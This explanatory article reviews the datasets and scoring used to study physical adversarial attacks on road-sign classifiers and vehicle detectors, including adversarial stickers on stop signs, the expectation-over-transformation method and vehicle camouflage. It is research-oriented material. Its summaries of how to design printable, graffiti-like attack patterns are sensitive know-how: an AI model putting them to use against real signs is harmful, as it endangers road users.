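# Road-sign and car image datasets used to test adversarial attacks on object recognition

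## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what does a dataset do in testing one?

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real object, computed in advance, that causes a computer vision model to make a mistake when a camera films the object. The change can be a sticker, a poster or a coat of paint. Cars use vision models to read road signs and locate other vehicles. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether such changes can fool these models, mostly with a small number of public image datasets. In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model they had built classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

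That model was a classifier, which does only part of what a car needs. Traffic sign classification identifies the type of sign in an image already cropped to that sign. Traffic sign detection finds signs in a whole street scene and marks each with a box, usually labelled with the sign's type. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) surveyed the literature and found that attacks on classifiers still dominated.

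The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Attackers usually find one by keeping the model fixed and adjusting the picture in small steps until the model is likely to give a wrong answer. Training does the reverse, adjusting the model to reduce its errors on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker can alter every pixel of an image file, but cannot control the background behind a sign on a street. A camera may also miss very faint changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt and colleagues therefore confined their pattern to part of the sign's face and added a penalty for colours that print badly.

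A patch is an attack pattern confined to one area of the object or scene. A camouflage is a pattern spread over a vehicle's surface so that it works from many sides (Eykholt and colleagues instead use the word for stickers that pass as graffiti). A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as the speed limit above, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. Detectors are also open to hiding attacks, which make them miss a real sign or car, and appearing attacks, which make them report a sign that is not there.

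Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and internal parameters. This assumption is generous, but according to NIST the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on an accessible model, called the surrogate (NIST calls it a substitute), and then tries it on a model whose inner workings are unknown.

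### The three jobs of a dataset

Such a test uses images to train the model under attack, to optimise the attacker's pattern, and to measure how often the pattern succeeds. One dataset can serve all three purposes, but it is better to use different images for each, because a pattern tuned to particular photographs tends to do better on those than on new ones. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) trained their detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a worldwide collection with over 300 sign types. They then took a separate benchmark of 14,651 real signs, optimised one patch per sign type on some of its images (5 per type in the version with 100 types, 50 per type in a simpler version with 11), and tested the patches on the remaining images.

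A model's training data can leave it unable to recognise the object that researchers want to attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, trained a classifier on German signs and found that it could not recognise American stop signs at all. Both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, so differences between the photographs may matter as much as differences between the signs. There is no point in attacking a model that already misreads the clean object, so the group added 150 of its own cropped photographs to the training set, which left 30 for the attack. Eykholt and colleagues avoided a similar mismatch by replacing the German stop signs in their data with American ones.

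The training data also determine which signs researchers can attack. COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, has a label for stop signs but no other traffic signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) could therefore use a ready-made detector trained on COCO for stop signs, but had to retrain on TT100K, a Chinese street-scene dataset, for speed limit signs.

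To attack a general-purpose detector called YOLO, Lu and colleagues optimised each pattern on a single photograph of a stop sign, printed the result on A4 paper and photographed it again. With one of their three methods, the detector found the altered signs 45% as often as the clean ones from half a metre away, but 96% as often from 1.5 metres, where the fine pattern had faded. The second figure is shaky because the detector found only 28% of the clean prints at that distance. One coarser pattern, made against the classifier, was more effective from further away. Both cases suggest that a pattern fitted to one view may work best at one distance.

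The way an attack is scored can overstate its success, even when the pattern is sound. Before each classification, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the image to the sign by hand and resized it to a standard size. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), a reply to their work, argued that this step largely removes the effects of scale and viewing angle, which a physical test is supposed to examine. The objection has some force, because the targeted success rate of one sticker design against the American-sign classifier averaged 70% with partly random crops, compared with 100% with careful crops. Testing on drawn signs can also overstate success. When Hingun and colleagues designed and scored patches on clean drawings of signs pasted into street photographs, a small patch fooled one detector 73.1% of the time, but the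 rate on real signs was 39.2%.

### Why a pattern needs many views

A car approaching a stop sign sees it first as a few pixels and then larger, from a changing angle, in whatever light there is. The remedy for a pattern that works from only one spot is to optimise its average effect over many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered pattern x′ that solves

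$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here x is the original surface, t is one way of viewing it (a rotation, a distance, a level of brightness), and T is the full range of views and how often each occurs. P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen wrong answer y*. The last term measures how different the altered and original surfaces look from the same view, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern. 𝔼 is the average over the views in T. The program can't compute that average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random batch of views and improves the pattern for that batch.

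Athalye and colleagues tried the method on a 3D-printed turtle, with "rifle" as the intended wrong answer. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier answered "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. The attack worked less often on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso", as intended, in 59 photographs. In simulation, they also covered ten whole objects with patterns, including a car and a taxi, which makes this work a precursor of vehicle camouflage. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer in an average of 83.4% of views of those objects. An attack that must work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the surface.

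The method makes a pattern robust only to the views in T, which are the attacker's guess at the conditions the pattern will face. An attacker can easily make views by rotating and brightening a single photograph. Eykholt and colleagues objected that such synthetic changes may miss subtle physical effects, so they combined them with real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Datasets therefore need varied images. If a dataset holds only close, frontal, daylight photographs of stop signs, the resulting pattern may work only under those conditions, and a scoring set of the same kind will not reveal the weakness.

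### What the labels have to record

A dataset needs labels as well as photographs. A class label gives the type of sign in a cropped image, which is enough to train and score a classifier. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), used in many sign attacks, supplies class labels. A detector also needs a bounding box, the rectangle around each object in the full scene. An outline mask marks every pixel that belongs to the object. A 3D box gives a vehicle's position, size and heading in space. A flat rectangle doesn't determine these, since a small car nearby and a lorry far off can fill the same one. Heading matters particularly for camouflage because it determines which part of the paintwork faces the camera.

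Masks matter when a researcher adds a patch to a photograph by computer. Hingun and colleagues fitted a polygon or an ellipse to the outline of each sign and derived reference points from the fitted shape. Their program used these points to tilt the patch to match the sign. The street photographs came from Mapillary Vistas, which had masks but put all traffic signs in one class. To get more detailed classes, the group trained a classifier on MTSD, which had those classes but no masks, and used it to name the signs in Vistas. They then checked its answers against the fitted shapes and corrected the doubtful ones by hand.

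### How researchers count success

The attack success rate is the share of test images or runs in which the attack has the intended effect. Papers differ in which images they include. Eykholt and colleagues include a photograph only if the model reads the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, so that errors can be attributed to the stickers rather than a bad view. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, include all attacked images.

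Suppose a test uses 100 pairs of stop sign photographs, each showing a clean sign and a stickered one from the same spot. The model classifies 80 of the clean signs correctly. In those 80 pairs, it classifies the stickered sign as the speed limit sign the attacker intended 40 times and as some other wrong sign 16 times. In the other 20 pairs, it classifies the stickered sign as that speed limit sign 15 times. The first rule counts only the 80 pairs, so the targeted success rate is 40/80, or 50%. The second counts all 100 pairs, so the rate is 55/100, or 55%. The untargeted rate, which includes every wrong classification, is 56/80, or 70%, under the first rule.

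A success rate of zero can also mislead, because the model could misread every sign without giving the answer the attacker wanted, as Pavlitska and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) counts an image only if the attack succeeds within a set number of optimisation rounds, so the rate also depends on how much computing the researcher allows.

For detectors, Hingun and colleagues take the signs that the model detects without a patch and count those that it misses or mislabels once the patch is on. An appearing attack needs a different rule because there is no real sign to miss. *DETOUR* (2026), which covers attacks planted during a detector's training, counts an image as a success if at least one false object of the chosen class appears. An attack meant to hide a class succeeds only if the detector misses every object of that class in the image.

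Many papers on detectors instead report a fall in average precision, a standard measure according to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025). One version, AP@0.5, counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels. A predicted box of the same size shifted 20 pixels to the right scores 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, and counts as correct. Shifted 50 pixels, it scores 5,000/15,000, or 0.33, and counts as a false alarm, even though it covers half the sign.

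Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects found. The calculation goes through the predictions from most to least confident. Each time recall rises, it adds the increase multiplied by the precision at that point. For example, if a detector predicts four boxes in a test with four stop signs, and the first, second and fourth boxes are correct, AP@0.5 is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Papers that cover several types of object average AP over the types and call the result mAP.

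If a patch shrinks the second and fourth boxes to the upper part of their signs, with an intersection over union of 0.4, both become false alarms and AP@0.5 drops to 0.25, yet the detector still puts a box on the same three signs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show the same effect with pedestrians. In their examples, mAP falls almost to zero while no person goes completely undetected. They propose counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches that person at all, arguing that a car would still brake for a partly detected pedestrian. The argument seems weaker for road signs, because a box around the top of a speed limit sign may cut off the number, and the car would then locate the sign without learning the limit.

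## Why are road signs and cars chosen as targets?

Eykholt and colleagues gave four reasons for choosing road signs. Signs look simple, which makes it hard to hide a pattern on them. Cameras capture them from changing distances and angles. Signs matter for road safety. Finally, an attacker who cannot get into a car's systems can still alter a sign.

Road signs are a hard test of the method because they are simple and seen under changing conditions, but that doesn't make them a likely target. An earlier attack on face recognition used printed eyeglass frames, with little variation in pose, distance or lighting, and Eykholt and colleagues wanted a less stable setting. Their method also worked on a microwave oven, which a general-purpose classifier labeled as a phone after they added a single sticker. Misclassifying a microwave doesn't obviously harm anyone, though, so the practical reasons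 for choosing signs are safety and access.

An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign rather than cover or steal it because a stickered sign that people still read correctly may stay up much longer. Covering or stealing the sign requires the same access and no computing, but it also affects human drivers, so somebody will probably report it. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti because most people expect to see it on signs and ignore it. The advantage of stickers matters only if cars use the signs they read and nothing else in the car corrects the error.

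### How widely cars read signs

Camera-based sign recognition is common in cars in the United States. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands of 2023. They found direct evidence of the function for at least 13, and the other two, Chevrolet and Subaru, may also have it. The 13 brands sold about 10.7 million of the roughly 15.6 million vehicles sold in the country that year. The number sold with sign recognition could be lower than 10.7 million, because a brand may fit it to only some of its models, or higher, because smaller brands may have it too.

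Cars also differ in which signs they recognise. Before trying any attacks on production cars, Wang and colleagues showed unaltered signs to four car models from 2023 and 2024. Three recognised speed limit signs, two recognised stop signs, and only one recognised both.

European Union law gives carmakers a reason to build cars that can read speed limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes intelligent speed assistance compulsory, a system that alerts the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit. According to the trade publication Just Auto, the requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles from July 2024. The system must let the driver exceed the limit. The driver can also switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start.

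The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules. A car must recognise every numerical speed limit sign that applies to it, normally within two seconds of passing the sign. It may do so "through direct visual observation of road signs or other effective methods", so a camera is not strictly compulsory. In a real driving test, the system must also have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance, and for at least 80% on each of three kinds of road. The rules do not require cars to recognise stop signs.

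The approval tests use signs in good condition, without significant damage or anything covering them, so they exclude signs with attack stickers. The European Commission lists manipulated signs, along with missing and vandalised ones, among the reasons why the driver always remains responsible.

A car can pass the distance test and still get many signs wrong. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British centre that assesses vehicles for insurers. The worst car had the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Suppose a 10-kilometre route has 20 changes of limit, and a car misreads 5 of them but corrects each error after 180 metres. It is wrong for 900 metres, so it scores 91% by distance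 but 75% by changes. An attack on one sign could likewise barely change the distance score.

The effect of a misread speed limit depends on what the car does with it. If the car only displays the limit, an attentive driver can ignore the mistake. When cruise control is holding the car's speed, the European Commission's rules require the car either to slow down to the limit it has detected or to warn the driver with visual and audible signals. All three cars in the Thatcham tests sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 100 mph. Awan reports that such errors can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the sign-reading system is linked to adaptive cruise control.

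### Can anything else correct a misread sign?

In their 2023 survey, Pavlitska and colleagues argue that sign recognition depends on camera images alone, so other sensors such as lidar cannot make up for its errors. This seems right for speed limits. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a sign's flat plate, but a camera has to read the number printed on it. The argument is less certain for stop signs, because lidar might detect their octagonal shape at close range. Radar or lidar may also detect a vehicle crossing the car's path in time for the car to brake, even if it has failed to recognize the stop sign.

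However, the argument leaves out stored map data. The European Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art. The map supplier HERE Technologies claims in *HERE ISA Map is the preferred choice for automakers* (2024) that more than 70 brands from 33 manufacturers have chosen its data, software or services for speed assistance. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that many cars have a map as a backup to the camera.

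Maps are most useful when the camera detects no sign. Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars, builds map data from what vehicles with its systems record. The company says these data can supply the speed limit when a tree blocks a sign or weather has worn it down. They should also help against an attack that keeps the camera system from detecting a sign, provided the map dates from before the attack.

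When the camera misreads a speed limit sign with high confidence, the car has two conflicting limits, one from the camera and one from the map, and must choose between them. In the preamble to its rules, the European Commission gives numerical signs on the road precedence over any other information in the car. This makes practical sense because roadworks and new limits can appear on signs before they reach a map. But if an attack makes a 30 km/h sign look like an 80 km/h sign to the camera, and the manufacturer has applied the principle by always trusting the camera, the false reading will override a correct map. A more cautious system could reject readings that the map makes implausible, but it might then ignore a genuine temporary limit.

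Some cars may have no map data. Electronic Design's *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* describes a product intended to meet the EU rules without map or positioning data from other suppliers. Pavlitska and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for camera-only cars and for cases where a false reading overrides a car's map data.

### How much is convenience?

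Safety is one reason to study attacks on signs, but signs are also convenient to work with. They are flat, so it is easy to add a sticker to a photograph of one by computer. They follow a national standard, so a pattern designed for one stop sign should fit others of the same design. Pavlitska and colleagues add that researchers can easily print an altered sign and put it in place of a real one. Labelled photographs are free to download, and Eykholt and colleagues also released their trained classifiers, which later groups could attack without training their own.

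The field relies on few image datasets. Pavlitska and colleagues tabulated 19 papers on sign attacks, and 13 of them use GTSRB, the German benchmark. Another four use LISA, a collection of American signs, or COCO. The remaining two use the Chinese dataset TT100K.

COCO is probably a major reason that work on detectors focuses on stop signs, because it labels no other traffic sign. Several early groups attacked ready-made detectors trained on it. One group made a detector label a stop sign as a person or a sports ball, and chose those labels because the objects resemble a stop sign in shape and size. The group could not choose a more dangerous label, such as a speed limit sign, because COCO did not include one.

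Earlier choices of target also influence later ones. Wang and colleagues tested stop signs and 25 mph signs partly because these were already the most popular targets. They were also the only signs on which earlier groups had demonstrated physical attacks that transferred to unknown models. The team had safety reasons too, since a missed stop sign can lead to a collision at a junction and a 25 mph limit usually applies in residential or school areas.

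Safety alone hardly explains the focus on stop signs and speed limit signs. A car that misses a no-entry sign may meet oncoming traffic, and one that misses a give-way sign may pull out in front of another vehicle. The practical case for testing speed limit signs is stronger than for stop signs, because EU law requires new cars to recognise speed limits and more of the cars that Wang and colleagues examined could recognise them. Stop signs seem to be prominent more because COCO has a label for them and because of a well-known 2017 experiment. A researcher who picks a stop sign because it is easy to attack can still learn something about safety.

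### The separate case for vehicles

Vehicles are less convenient targets because their bodies are curved and a camera sees different panels from each side. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, explain that flat printed patches often fail when the viewpoint changes, and that research has gradually shifted towards patterns for three-dimensional surfaces such as vehicle bodywork. Their method needs a 3D model of the target and, for each image, the lighting and the target's position relative to the camera. A program uses this information to repaint the vehicle correctly in every view.

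The safety argument is more direct for cars than for signs. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may hit it, while one that misses a speed limit sign leaves the driver without that information. A European Parliament and Council regulation requires cars and vans to have emergency braking that can detect obstacles and moving vehicles ahead. A second phase adds pedestrians and cyclists.

A car is a large solid object that radar and lidar can also detect, so a pattern that fools the camera might not fool the whole system. The danger is greater for a car that relies on cameras alone. Such a car could compare its detector's output with that of another vision model, but one pattern may fool both. Liu and colleagues report attacks that work simultaneously on a detector and a second model, which either estimates distance from a single image or labels every pixel by the type of object it shows.

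It is harder to see why anyone would carry out this attack on the road. People who paint their own cars so that other cars fail to detect them risk being hit, and repainting somebody else's car is conspicuous. An owner might more plausibly want to avoid surveillance, since cameras on buildings, roads and drones can use the same kind of detector to find vehicles. Testing this threat requires different images from testing collision risk, because a drone's camera mostly captures the roof and bonnet, while a following car's camera captures the back.

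### Recorded incidents

In the works cited here, the argument for concern rests on experiments rather than recorded malicious incidents. Eykholt and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both introduce their work by describing possible harm, but neither introduction cites a crash or a crime in which someone used a computed pattern on a public road. The altered city sign that Eykholt and colleagues reproduce as an example carries ordinary graffiti. The European Commission's reference to manipulated signs doesn't mention a particular case either.

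This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an attack would be hard to recognise. Stickers can look like vandalism, and a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard has little reason to suspect an attack, since even the best car in the Thatcham tests was wrong at about one in ten speed limit changes. To show that a sticker caused the error, an investigator would probably need the images the car recorded and a way to run its model on the same sign without the sticker.

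## What do the two standard sign-classification datasets contain?

Most attacks on traffic sign classifiers use one of two datasets, both taken from video that researchers filmed while driving. The German benchmark, GTSRB, has 51,840 images, each cropped closely around one sign. These images show only about 1,700 physical signs, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. LISA, the American collection, has 6,610 full video frames with 7,855 labelled signs.

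### How researchers made GTSRB

Researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen built GTSRB for a competition at a 2011 conference on neural networks. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report recording about 10 hours of video on several types of German road. They filmed only in daytime, in March, October and November 2010, at 25 frames a second and 1360×1024 pixels. They describe the labelling as manual, but the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data, calls it semi-automatic, so people probably marked the signs with some help from software.

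A camera in a passing car records the same sign many times. In *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues call the resulting series of images a track, and each physical sign has at most one track in the dataset. The raw tracks had between about 5 and 250 images, depending on the car's speed and the sign's position. A slow pass produces many nearly identical images. Cars often pass stop signs, give-way signs and low speed limits slowly, so the raw tracks would have overrepresented these types.

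The group therefore discarded every track with fewer than 30 images, and then every sign type with fewer than nine tracks. From each remaining track they kept 30 evenly spaced images. They kept more than one because a sign is coarse at a distance and often blurred up close, and the light and background change during a pass. This left 43 of the original 70 sign types and 51,840 of 144,769 labelled images. In the 2011 paper, the starting number is about 133,000, from the same 2,416 physical signs. Pavlitska and colleagues give the final total as 51,839 in their 2024 paper, which is not a multiple of 30, so one track is probably an image short.

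Some of the 43 types are much more common than others. About a third of the images show speed limit signs, while a type with only nine tracks has 270 images. Roughly three quarters of each type went into the training set, so a classifier may learn a rare type from six or seven physical signs. If an attack on one of those types succeeds, it may be partly because the classifier had so little training data.

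Each image includes a border around the sign of about 10%, with a minimum of 5 pixels. The label gives the sign's type and its exact position in the image. Published sizes differ because some refer to the whole image and others to the sign alone. The Institut für Neuroinformatik gives a range of 15×15 to 250×250 pixels for the images, whereas both papers give 15×15 to 222×193 for the signs. The two minimums are hard to reconcile, since a 15×15 sign with a 5-pixel border on each side would make a 25×25 image.

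### Why the split keeps tracks together

The official test set has 12,630 images, which leaves 39,210 for training. At 30 images per track, the training set covers about 1,307 physical signs and the test set 421. Stallkamp and colleagues randomly assigned tracks to the two sets within each sign type, but kept all the images of each physical sign in the same set.

If a researcher instead pooled all the images and picked 20% at random for testing, an average of 24 images of each sign would go into the training set and 6 into the test set. Practically every test image would then show a sign that also appears in the training set. A classifier could score well by memorizing individual signs, with their particular dirt, lighting and background, so the score would not show how well it classifies new signs. Stallkamp and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier result of 95.5% on some 36,000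 images of Spanish signs, which were split at random, preserving only the proportions of the sign types.

Even with the official split, validation scores can come out too high. Researchers often set aside part of the training data as a validation set for choosing between versions of a model. If they pick those images at random, the set will contain near-copies of images the model trained on. To avoid this, the organisers supply a validation set that also keeps each track's images together.

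Attackers face a similar problem when they design a pattern on some images of a sign and test it on others from the same track. That test may be good enough for an attacker who wants to alter one particular stop sign, but it is weak evidence that the pattern would work on a stop sign on another street.

The 12,630 test images also measure accuracy less precisely than the same number of unrelated images would, because each track shows a single sign and a classifier tends to get its images right or wrong together. The best system in the 2011 competition misclassified half the images of one priority-road sign, in which overexposure had washed out the yellow centre. Those images accounted for more than 15% of the system's errors.

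### A task with little room for improvement

The winner was a committee of convolutional neural networks, which learn their own visual features from images. It combined the networks' answers and classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. Thirty-two people, who each classified about 400 images, averaged 98.84%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard lists a later result of 99.71%, from a network with components that learn to straighten and rescale the image.

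These percentages correspond to about 68 errors for the committee and 37 for the later network. The difference of about 31 images is roughly the number in one track, so a single difficult sign could account for it. Researchers therefore can't learn much from small differences near the top of the leaderboard.

The comparison with people needs some care too. Stallkamp and colleagues also had one person, the best of eight in a trial, classify the whole test set. This person scored 99.22% and made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels, so the committee's advantage must have come from smaller signs. More than 70% of the person's errors were on speed limits, mainly at low resolution. A driver would see the same sign larger a moment later. (The results in the 2011 paper, for an earlier test set, include a human score of 99.81%. It is ranked below 98.97% and is probably a misprint.)

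High accuracy on clean images is useful in attack research because the model then makes few errors that the stickers did not cause. However, clean accuracy no longer separates good models from bad ones. The eight networks that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on GTSRB all scored between 96% and 99.5% on clean images, but their responses to attacks differed widely.

The task is also much narrower than recognizing signs on the road. Every image is a daytime photo cropped to a sign of one of 43 known types, so GTSRB doesn't test whether a model can find a sign in a street scene, distinguish it from a similar-looking advertisement, or recognize it at night.

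### What LISA adds

LISA is named after the Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles at the University of California, San Diego. Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund (2012) introduced the dataset in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* because existing public collections had no American signs. Only two of the papers they surveyed dealt with American signs, and both covered only speed limit signs.

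A model trained on European signs is a poor substitute for one trained on American signs. Most European signs follow the Vienna Convention, an international agreement that gives each broad category of sign its own shape and strong colours. *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015) points out that many American signs are white rectangles that carry only text. The stop sign is an exception because Europe and the United States share it.

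UC San Diego's official *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page lists 47 sign types. The frames come from different cameras, some colour and some greyscale, and range from 640×480 to 1024×522 pixels. The signs measure between 6×6 and 168 pixels on the longest edge. Each label records the sign's type, position and size, whether something partly covers it, and whether it stands on a side road, which is useful because a car should not obey a stop sign meant for another road.

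The weather varies much less than the cameras. Møgelmose and colleagues, who made LISA, advise anyone interested in bad weather to look elsewhere, because they filmed in sunny Southern California. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, say that LISA includes variations in weather, but the account from the dataset's makers is more reliable. This means that neither LISA nor GTSRB is much use for testing whether an attack works in snow or after dark.

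### Why later papers describe LISA differently

One frame can show several signs, so the 6,610 frames have 7,855 labels. In a master's thesis, Møgelmose (2012) rounds the number of labelled signs to "nearly 8000". Some papers give the number of signs as the number of frames. Tadessa and colleagues, for example, report more than 7,800 annotated frames.

The San Diego group later extended LISA with footage of city streets, filmed in spring 2014 with a single colour camera at 1280×960 pixels. The extension added 6,094 labels on 5,638 frames, bringing the total to 13,949 labels on 12,248 frames. In a paper, "LISA" alone could mean the original or the combined set, although the attack papers discussed here appear to use the original.

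Papers also disagree about whether LISA can support detection. Pavlitska and colleagues write that datasets like GTSRB and LISA typically have only a class label for each image and therefore suit only classification. This is fair for GTSRB in practice, because its boxes mark signs inside crops that show almost none of the street. It is wrong for the original LISA, which gives the position of every labelled sign in a full frame. Møgelmose and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the expanded dataset in 2015. The confusion probably arises because attack papers usually cut the signs out of the frames and discard the rest.

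### The subsets that attack papers use

Eykholt and colleagues found that some LISA sign types had far more images than others, so they kept only the 17 types with the most training examples. They used these to train LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers that became a standard target for attacks in later papers. They also trained a larger classifier, GTSRB-CNN, on the German data, with American stop signs replacing the German ones.

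Later groups selected sign types differently. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) used the 16 types with the best image quality, to reduce both the imbalance and the number of extremely blurred images. Pavlitska and colleagues used the 16 most common types, from a version of the dataset that Zhong and colleagues had prepared for an earlier attack. Tadessa and colleagues kept all 47 types.

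| Work | Sign types | Images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 17 most common | not stated | 91% |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 of best quality | 3,509 training, 1,148 validation | 98.69% |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | 16 most common | 6,834 | 99.71% |
| Tadessa and colleagues | all 47 | about 7,800 | 84.93% |

The first three accuracy figures are for the same network design, LISA-CNN, so the rise from 91% to 99.71% must come from the choice of images, how each group split them, or the training. Wu and colleagues made classifying unattacked images easier by avoiding the most blurred ones, which are exactly the kind a physical attack has to work in.

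The 16-type version also suggests how unbalanced LISA is. If all 6,834 images come from the original 7,855 labels, the 16 types make up 87% of the dataset, leaving about 1,000 images for the other 31 types, or roughly 33 each. The San Diego group labelled every fifth frame of video, so 33 images may show only a few physical signs. This may partly explain the low accuracy that Tadessa and colleagues report, though they also used a different network and trained it for only 10 rounds.

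Leakage is a greater danger with LISA than with GTSRB. The original LISA dataset lacks a dedicated test set, which Møgelmose and colleagues mention as a feature of the 2014 extension, so each group that uses the original has to make its own split. Pavlitska and colleagues describe theirs only as 80:20. Tadessa and colleagues write that theirs preserves the proportions of the sign types, a precaution that the makers of GTSRB considered insufficient. If either group split individual images at random, pictures of the same physical sign probably ended up in both the training and test sets. A split that avoids this is possible because, according to Møgelmose and colleagues, every labelled frame can be traced to its source video.

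GTSRB is free to download and use, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik asks only that users cite the 2011 paper. UC San Diego releases LISA under an academic licence agreement, so a company would have to check whether it may use the images. The UC San Diego group presented LISA's original videos as a new feature of the dataset in 2012 but listed them as not public in 2015, and the official page says only that the full version will be available soon. The 2014 extension does include video.

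### What is lost at 32×32 pixels

The classifiers in these studies accept images of one fixed size, so researchers have to resize every crop. In the 2011 competition, teams chose their own sizes. The winning committee used 48×48 pixels, while a team from New York University used 32×32. GTSRB-CNN is based on the New York design. Wu and colleagues also use 32×32, as do Pavlitska and colleagues, who call it common in the literature. None of these groups gives a reason for the size related to attacks, so it seems to be a habit inherited from early classifiers.

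The stop sign in the tests by Eykholt and colleagues measures 76 cm. If it fills an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of the sign. With a 10% border on each side, as in GTSRB, the sign is about 27 pixels wide and each pixel covers nearly 3 cm. The largest sign in GTSRB is 222 pixels wide. At that width, each pixel would cover 3.4 mm of the stop sign.

Shrinking an image usually blends everything inside each new pixel into one colour. A line 1 cm wide can make a pixel slightly darker or lighter, but the line's shape is lost. Alternating dark and light stripes need at least two pixels per pair, so any pair narrower than about 5 cm blurs into grey. Larger stickers remain visible, such as the 7×7-pixel rectangles that Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to resist. These would be about 17 cm square on a stop sign that fills the image.

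This coarseness can help an attacker who knows the input size, because a pattern of large blocks is easy to print and stays recognisable from farther away than fine detail does. But success at 32×32 doesn't show that the same stickers would fool a model with a larger input, in which the letters on the sign would also be sharper. Higher resolution alone doesn't prevent attacks, though. Tadessa and colleagues used 128×128 pixels, and a simple attack still cut their classifier's accuracy from 84.93% to 17.26%, although it altered the whole image file rather than a real sign.

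Resizing also changes a sign's proportions. Møgelmose and colleagues report that speed limit signs and other rectangular signs in LISA are typically about 0.8 times as wide as tall. Resizing one to a square makes it look 25% wider. An attacker who designs a pattern on the square image has to undo this stretch before printing, or the stickers will not line up with the design.

The original photograph limits how much detail a classifier can get from a distant sign. LISA's smallest signs are 6×6 pixels, and enlarging them to 32×32 adds no detail. If such a sign were a stop sign, each original pixel would cover almost 13 cm of its width, and most of a sticker's pattern would be lost before the classifier received the image.

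## What do the datasets of whole street scenes add?

To train a detector, researchers need images of whole streets that show each sign at the size a car's camera records it, among shopfronts, advertisements and often other signs. Public datasets of this kind include GTSDB from Germany, Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K) from China, ARTS from the United States and the worldwide Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD).

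### A small sign in a large image

General object detectors have mostly been trained on pictures in which the object is large. In two standard collections of everyday photographs, the box around an object fills about 20% of the image on average. A typical sign in a street scene might measure 80×80 pixels in a 2000×2000 image, or 0.16% of the area. *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the TT100K dataset partly for this reason.

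The TT100K images give a rough idea of how these sizes relate to distance on the road. Each is a slice of a panorama 8,192 pixels wide. If the panorama covers 360 degrees, a sign 60 cm across is about 78 pixels wide at 10 metres and 20 pixels wide at 40 metres. At 40 metres, a 20 cm sticker on the sign would be less than 7 pixels wide. An attacker who wants to hide the sign at that distance can change very few pixels, but the detector also has few pixels from which to detect it.

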